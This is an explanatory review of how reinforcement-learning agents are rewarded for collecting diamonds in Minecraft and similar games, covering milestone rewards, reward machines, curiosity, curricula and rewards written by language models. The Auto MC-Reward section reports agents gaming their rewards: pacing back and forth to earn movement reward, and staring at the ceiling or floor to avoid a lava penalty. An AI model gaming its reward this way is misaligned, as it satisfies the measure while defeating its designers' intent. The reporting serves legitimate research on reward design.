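Recorded play removes one of the main reasons for milestone rewards, because the agent no longer has to find its first diamond by luck. Dreamer 4 could start a simulated practice run from a recorded moment just before a player reached the ore, so it could have learned even from a reward for diamonds alone.

The long delay before the reward would still have been a problem. Dreamer 4 has the same discount factor as DreamerV3, so the reward would mostly have improved the agent's play in the last minute or so before the diamond. The agent would have had to rely on imitation for everything earlier, and imitation without prompts produced an iron pickaxe in at most one episode out of 1,000. An agent trained this way might have become good at mining diamonds but rarely got far enough to try. This is a guess, since the paper reports no such run.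 The paper lists the automatic discovery of goals that break up long tasks as future work.

### Later results on the same challenge

Diamonds are no longer difficult for some kinds of agent to collect. In *EviCraft* (2026), an agent based on the language model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash reached the diamond in 90% of runs under one set of conditions and 32% under another. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) goes well beyond diamonds, as its title indicates. These agents act through tools or programs, so they face a different problem from an agent that must learn mouse and keyboard control from recordings.

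The best result on Dreamer 4's own challenge comes from a version of Ryu and colleagues' Mirror trained on the contractors' recorded actions. Unlike the version that learned by trial and error, it had no practice in the game. It got a diamond in 5.5% of 128 episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. The improvement is too large to be chance, but with only seven diamonds for each agent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 22.

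Ryu and colleagues kept the prompts in Mirror. They divided the route into 16 subgoals, used the game logs to find where players completed each one, and wrote a text prompt for each. The prompt for the stone pickaxe even includes the ingredients: "Craft a stone pickaxe using cobblestone and sticks in the crafting grid."

Before each short stretch of play, the program that chooses prompts reads the inventory and works backwards from the diamond through the recipes to find the first thing the agent still needs, rather than following a fixed sequence. It also has the agent collect spare wood before going underground and pick up the crafting table after each use.

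This may matter a great deal when the agent dies. Both challenges let it continue after death, but an agent that has lost its pickaxe needs to make another. Mirror's program would detect the missing tool and return to the right step. If Dreamer 4's sequence only moves forward, an agent that died near the end would keep receiving the prompt to mine diamonds without a pickaxe. Mirror's trial-and-error version died within the first half hour in 48 of its 128 episodes, so deaths are common enough for this to make a difference.

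Ryu and colleagues attribute Mirror's lead to splitting the work between a video network and an action network. But Mirror was also much larger, at 14 billion parameters, and started from a video model that NVIDIA had already trained. No experiment separates the effects of these advantages from those of the better prompts.

*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) returns to the older ObtainDiamond task, which has inventory readings and simpler crafting. Its controller learns from recorded segments relabelled with instructions. Part of the training concerns a stop signal, which presumably lets the controller indicate when it has finished an instruction. Mirror uses hand-written code for that decision. The evaluation still adds up milestone rewards.

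Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that Mirror needed a separate program to set its subgoals for the hour-long task, but not for tasks of three to five minutes. They also had to make the video network follow its prompts closely. With weaker guidance, it often moved on to the next subgoal after repeated failures, without the item it needed.

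## What happens when the designer's milestones are removed or replaced?

Without milestone rewards or recordings to learn from, agents have seldom got past the first few items. Replacing the designer's milestones has worked better. Agents have learned the order of the items through practice, copied it from recordings, or followed milestones written by a language model, but in each case people still supplied the knowledge of which items mattered.

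Results from the best-known agents don't show how much the milestones contributed. Hafner and colleagues gave milestone rewards to every algorithm in the DreamerV3 comparison, and Baker and colleagues report no run of VPT rewarded only for diamonds. The evidence comes from other agents, mostly in simpler games or on shorter tasks.

### Rewarding only the diamond

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested a diamond-only reward in Craftium, a fast 3D block world modelled on Minecraft. The agent has to gather wood, stone, iron and a diamond, in that order, in a new world each episode. PPO made negligible progress in 10 million training steps. When the team added a *reward machine* written by the language model GPT-4o, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence.

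A reward machine is a small set of states that records how far the agent has got. Formally, it consists of:

- a set of states U, with a starting state and one or more final states
- a set of events Σ, such as "get wood"
- a labelling function L, which checks the game and reports which event has just happened
- a transition rule δ(u, σ), which gives the next state when event σ happens in state u
- a reward rule R, which sets the reward for each transition

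The agent's total reward at each step is the game's own reward plus the machine's. GPT-4o wrote this machine for Craftium:

| Current state | Event that changes it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Get wood | 0.25 |
| Has found wood | Get stone | 0.50 |
| Has found stone | Get iron | 0.75 |
| Has found iron | Get a diamond | 1.25 |

The table corrects apparent misprints in the published version, which attaches all four rewards to the starting state. Only wood can trigger a transition from that state, so an agent trained on the published version as written would receive no reward for stone, iron or diamonds.

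This is a milestone reward with four milestones that the agent must reach in order. The machine also gave the agent a description of its current subgoal, much like Dreamer 4's prompts. Creus Castanver and colleagues tested descriptions and rewards separately and together in a grid world where one agent had to learn up to ten tasks at once. Descriptions alone gave a weak signal, rewards alone worked better, and the combination worked best. They report no such comparison for Craftium, so the descriptions may account for part of the result there.

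PPO's failure in Craftium is only weak evidence that a diamond-only reward would be even less workable in Minecraft, where the usual route has twelve items. PPO found no diamonds in the DreamerV3 comparison even with all twelve milestone rewards and ten times as much training. Its discount factor in Craftium was 0.99, which reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to 0.004% of its value. A stronger algorithm that gave more weight to distant rewards might eventually succeed with a diamond-only reward.

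#### Starting from a trained agent

A reward for success alone can fail even when the agent has already learned to play. The closest test of whether prior learning reduces the need for milestones is the underground search in Auto MC-Reward, where the agent starts with an iron pickaxe and only has to find diamond ore. Li and colleagues started with a policy trained by imitation, which found the ore in 38.9% of attempts. After reinforcement learning with a reward for success alone, it found the ore in 0.5%.

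Training had made the agent far worse. It often got stuck looking upwards, unable to break the rock around it, and it travelled only about a sixth as far as before. It stopped dying in lava because it no longer moved far enough to reach any.

This result is weaker evidence against rewarding only the goal than it looks, because the training was very short. It lasted 256,000 frames, about three and a half hours of play, and a single attempt could last up to 60,000 steps, so the agent may have received only a handful of rewards. Li and colleagues also kept a bonus for unpredictable actions, which VPT's designers had dropped. With few rewards to counteract it, that bonus could have caused much of the damage. The result shows that brief training on a rare reward can ruin a good policy, but not what would happen over the million or more episodes that VPT played.

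### Exploring without any reward

Some algorithms replace the designer's rewards with curiosity. They reward an agent for reaching situations that are new to it, in the hope that it will come across useful items. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) tested two of them in Crafter, a 2D game with an item chain similar to Minecraft's. The player sees the world from above, makes each tool with a single command, and needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond.

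Crafter normally gives 1 point for each of 22 achievements, once per episode, and adds or subtracts 0.1 points for each health point gained or lost. DreamerV3's Minecraft reward later took nearly the same form. Crafter's reward-free version gives the agent neither reward. Of the two curious agents, RND sought out images that were unfamiliar to a neural network, while Plan2Explore learned a world model and looked for situations that would improve the model the most.

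The table gives the percentage of all training episodes in which each agent reached each of the main milestones towards a diamond. The agents trained for a million steps. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, did best of the agents that trained with rewards.

| | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 with rewards | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100 |
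| Table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 32 |
| Iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Overall score | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

The overall score covers all 22 achievements. If sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, in per cent, the score is

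S = exp[(1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

The logarithm makes rare achievements count for more. Raising a success rate from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the sum as raising one from 90% to 95%.

Plan2Explore, a curiosity-driven agent, made a wooden pickaxe about ten times as often as random play did, so curiosity can lead an agent to the first few items in the chain without a list of milestones. But DreamerV2, with rewards, made one 18 times as often as Plan2Explore. Curiosity doesn't favor a pickaxe over anything else the agent hasn't seen, and a new world contains many other unfamiliar things.

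These results can't show whether curiosity alone could lead to a diamond, because the rewarded agents never reached iron either. A million steps is also very little practice. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it occasionally made iron tools.

### An automatic curriculum over 107 items

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, kept a list of items but made it much longer and had a program choose which ones the agent practised. In their Minecraft task, "Simon Says", the agent had to get whichever of 107 items the program named. The list included dirt, doors, rails and golden boots as well as the items needed for a diamond.

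The program chose the items by *learning progress*, meaning how fast the agent's success rate was changing:

1. It named an item, and the agent had five minutes to get it for a reward of 1 point.
2. It kept a running average of the agent's success rate for each item, p_fast, and a slower average that lagged behind, p_slow.
3. It calculated learning progress from the gap between the two.
4. It devoted about 90% of the practice to roughly the 20% of items with the most learning progress.

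The formula for learning progress was

LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / [p + 0.1(1 − 2p)]

The function f gives more weight to items that the agent rarely gets. Improving from a 10% to a 20% success rate counts about eight times as much as improving from 60% to 70%. The agent shows no progress on items it always or never gets, and it practices them little.

The vertical bars mean that a falling success rate counts too, so the program returns to items the agent is forgetting. When the team counted only improvements, the agent repeatedly practised above ground, forgot how to mine, and had to relearn it.

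#### How much the bonus for other items helped

The team also gave the agent a bonus for getting listed items that the program hadn't asked for. Within an episode, each further copy of an item was worth half as much as the one before. In the "fixed" version, every item on the list earned this bonus throughout training. In the "dynamic" version, an item stopped earning it once the agent could get that item on request more than 10% of the time.

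The table counts an item as learned if the agent got it in more than 5% of attempts.

| How the program chose items | Bonus for other items | Items learned | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 17 | Wooden tools |
| At random | Fixed | 43 | A few iron items |
| At random | Dynamic | About 70 | Most iron items |
| By learning progress | Dynamic | 82 | Half the gold items and a few diamond items |

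The first two rows come close to a direct test of milestone rewards in Minecraft. The fixed bonus is essentially a milestone reward with 107 items. Without it, the agent earned a reward only for the item it had been asked for, and it never learned to mine underground. That agent still got some practice with early items, because the program sometimes asked for logs or planks. An agent rewarded only for diamonds would not have had those easier tasks.

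With the fixed bonus, an agent asked for something difficult could earn more by collecting easy items it already knew how to get. This is a version of the conflict between milestones and the final goal, and the dynamic bonus reduced it by removing the points for easy items.

#### Who wrote the list

Kanitscheider and colleagues wrote the list of items that the tasks and the bonus depended on, but they didn't specify recipes or an order. The program moved from wooden tools to stone and then to iron because the agent could make progress on each group only after learning the one before.

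DreamerV3's milestone reward doesn't specify an order either, so the main difference is that the designer no longer needs to know which items lead to a diamond. The list can even contain mistakes. The team later realised that it included six further items that were impossible to get, but the program could largely ignore them because the agent made no progress on them.

The agent had other help. It could craft, place and equip items with single commands, and the program blocked any command that wouldn't work at that moment. The duration of a special attack action depended on the tool in the agent's hand. After each episode, the agent had a 50% chance of keeping its inventory for the next one, so its success with diamond items can't be compared to a diamond rate from an empty inventory.

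Each row of the table comes from a single 21-day run on 32 GPUs. The team says results varied little between runs and describes the paper as "partial work" released without the usual checks. The jump from 17 items to 43 is probably too large to be chance, but the 12-item gap between the last two rows is less certain.

### Inferring the steps from recordings

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) removed the milestone rewards from MineRL's ObtainDiamond task, leaving only the reward for a diamond. Its agent still collected a diamond in 0.1% of cases, within the competition's limit of 8 million steps. A diamond-only reward can therefore be enough if the agent has recordings it can use to work out the intermediate steps.

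The method is called *reward redistribution*. It takes the reward from the end of a successful episode and spreads it over the earlier events that seem to have led there. To find those events, the team borrowed a technique that biologists use to compare proteins:

1. A program measured how the image and inventory changed from one moment to the next in the recordings, and grouped similar changes together. After discarding very large groups and merging small ones, it had 19 types of event, such as getting a log.
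2. It gave each type of event a letter, so that a recording became a string of letters, like the sequence of amino acids in a protein.
3. It took the ten shortest recordings that ended with a diamond and lined them up so that matching events fell in the same column. Matches between rare events counted for more.
4. It built a profile of the events that the players had in common, and of the order in which they came.
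5. It scored new play by how well it matched the profile so far, and rewarded the agent whenever the score rose.

If S(τ_t) is the score for everything up to step t, the redistributed reward is

R_{t+1} = C · [S(τ_t) − S(τ_{t−1})]

The constant C scales the rewards so that, on average, they add up to the original reward for the recordings.

Suppose a diamond is worth 1 point and a complete recording scores 100 on the profile, so that C is 0.01. If making an iron pickaxe raises the agent's score from 40 to 55, the agent earns 0.15 points. But a correction at the end of the episode makes the total equal to the original reward, so an agent that dies with a score of 55 loses all 0.55 points it has earned.

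This correction serves the same purpose as Grześ's remedy for potential-based shaping. A cautious agent that makes pickaxes but never finds diamonds ends up with no reward, so redistribution doesn't change which policy is best.

#### From key events to a diamond

The full system resembled a competition pipeline more than a single agent with a new reward. The program marked a subgoal wherever the profile gave a large reward, which produced 31 subtasks. Each subtask had its own agent, trained by behavioural cloning and then in the game with PPO. A main agent ran the subtask agents in the profile's order but could depart from it. The subtask agents earned rewards for reaching their own subgoals, so the guarantee about the best policy doesn't directly cover them.

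A success rate of 0.1% over 31 subtasks implies that the agents completed each one about 80% of the time on average, assuming they had to complete them all. The low overall rate therefore comes mostly from the length of the chain. The later agents also did worse, because fewer recordings reached their stages and they could practise only after the earlier agents had succeeded.

#### Where the steps came from

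Align-RUDDER's agent got the item hierarchy from demonstrations by ten people who knew how to get a diamond, rather than discovering it itself. HDQfD, the 2019 competition winner, had also extracted its subgoals from players' inventories. Align-RUDDER improved on that method by looking for events that several players shared, which should filter out one person's detours.

Patil and colleagues write that the agent learned to mine a diamond "using only ten demonstrations". The program lined up ten recordings to find the steps, but according to the paper's appendix, the subtask agents learned from a larger pool, which included MineRL's separate recordings of people chopping trees and making iron pickaxes. The diamond task alone had 117 recordings, 67 of which ended with a diamond.

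The designers also made the right events easier to find. MineRL's inventory covers only 18 items, and the team gave the inventory as much weight as the whole image when comparing moments. The method works best with about 20 types of event, because with many more, meaningful matches are hard to distinguish from coincidences. It also needs players who follow broadly the same strategy. A game with hundreds of items and many routes to the goal would be harder to analyse this way.

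### Milestones written by a language model

Language models can supply milestones without recordings of play. They have learned from large amounts of text, which presumably includes many guides to getting diamonds because Minecraft is so popular.

#### A reward machine for the whole task

For ARM-FM, Creus Castanver and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the task and asked it to write a reward machine. They then prompted a model to criticise the draft, and alternated the two steps for several rounds. GPT-4o also wrote the code that detects each event in the game.

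Nobody corrected the Craftium machine, which the team credits to the model's existing knowledge of games like Minecraft. The team's other experiments support that explanation. In a grid world where the agent had to search side rooms for a key, the model's first machine gave too few rewards, and a person had to suggest rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In robot-arm tasks, the reward amounts led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person had to adjust them.

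The order "wood, stone, iron, diamond" came from GPT-4o rather than from the designers or the agent, and GPT-4o had most likely learned it from what people had written. This saves the designer effort, but it is much less useful for a task that nobody has written about.

The model's milestones can mislead an agent just as a designer's can. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their machines leave the best policy unchanged if the agent cannot gain points by repeating a cycle and the final reward is larger than everything the agent can earn before it. The Craftium machine meets the first condition. It gives a total of 1.5 points for the items before the diamond and 1.25 for the diamond, so it meets the second only if the game's own diamond reward is more than 0.25.

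Even then, the conflict between cautious and bold policies remains. If a cautious policy finds iron in 90% of episodes and a diamond in 1%, and a bold one finds iron in 70% and a diamond in 4%, the cautious policy scores higher unless a diamond is worth more than 5 points in total. This assumes that both find wood and stone equally often.

#### Detailed rewards within each step

Auto MC-Reward uses a language model for a different purpose. GPT-4 writes code that rewards the agent for small signs of progress within a step, such as getting closer to a tree. The code produces two numbers, one for reaching the goal or suffering a disaster and one for everyday progress, and the agent receives

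R = sgn(sparse) × 1 + sgn(dense) × 0.1

where sgn keeps only whether a number is positive, negative or zero. GPT-4 therefore decides what to reward or punish, but not how much.

After each round of training, GPT-4 reviewed the agent's failures and revised the code. The search for diamond ore took three revisions:

1. The agent moved back and forth to collect a reward for moving, so GPT-4 rewarded it for reaching new places instead.
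2. The agent kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view.
3. The agent learned to stare at the ceiling or the floor so that it wouldn't see lava, so GPT-4 added a limit on how far it could look up or down.

GPT-4's reward helped the agent only after these revisions. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent found ore in 38.9% of attempts. Training with GPT-4's first attempt at a reward lowered this to 35.1%, while training with the full system raised it to 45.2%. A curiosity reward, which requires no knowledge of the task, left the success rate almost unchanged at 39.3%.

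On the full task of getting a diamond from an empty inventory, the system succeeded 36.5% of the time in forests. Most of that success came from the starting policy, which already got a diamond in 28.8% of episodes. Li and colleagues had built that policy by taking VPT, a model trained on videos of people playing, and training it to imitate 153 hours of play by GITM. GITM is an agent that combines a language model's plans with hand-written controllers and gets a diamond 55% of the time. Its recordings also included labels for the item it was trying to get.

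GPT-4's rewards covered only four steps: getting logs, cobblestone, iron ore and the diamond. None of the 14 actions the policy learned is for crafting, so another part of the system presumably made the tools. The rewards made the agent better at finding things, but the sequence of items was already in place.

On open plains, where trees are rare, the starting policy never got a diamond because it couldn't find wood, the first item in the chain. After training with GPT-4's rewards, the agent got a diamond in 28.1% of episodes. A better reward for the first item was enough because the agent could already do most of the later steps.

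Li and colleagues still supplied knowledge of the game, but through the prompt and the reward code's inputs instead of the reward. They say that they gave GPT-4 no information about game strategy, yet they wrote in the prompt for the ore search that the agent is at level 11, "the most common level to find diamonds", and that breaking a block typically takes 60 consecutive attacks. The reward code could also read the distance to every type of block in view, whereas the agent had to judge distances from the image.

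#### Extra goals for an agent with milestones

Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, added goals from GPT-4 to an agent similar to DreamerV3. They called it DLLM. It works as follows:

1. Every 20 steps, a program describes the agent's health, inventory and equipment in words, and GPT-4 suggests five goals.
2. The world model learns to predict a description of what each action will change, as well as the next image.
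3. During imagined play, the program compares each predicted description with the goals. If one is similar enough, the agent earns an extra reward, but only the first time it reaches that goal in the imagined sequence.
4. The extra reward shrinks as a goal becomes familiar, so the agent doesn't keep repeating easy ones.

After 100 million steps, DLLM averaged 10.0 points, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3. Dynalang, which received the same GPT-4 goals as text but no reward for reaching them, averaged 8.9. This suggests that DLLM's advantage came from the rewards rather than from the extra information in the text.

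DLLM's higher average doesn't necessarily mean it found more diamonds. An agent can earn about 11 points without finding one, so the entire gain could have come from reaching the earlier items more often.

Liu and colleagues left all twelve of DreamerV3's milestone rewards in place. The agent was therefore given knowledge of the item hierarchy from two sources, the designer's list and whatever GPT-4 had learned from text. Their Minecraft experiment measures how much GPT-4's goals add to the designer's list. To test whether the goals could replace the list, they would need to train the same agent with the diamond as the only milestone reward.
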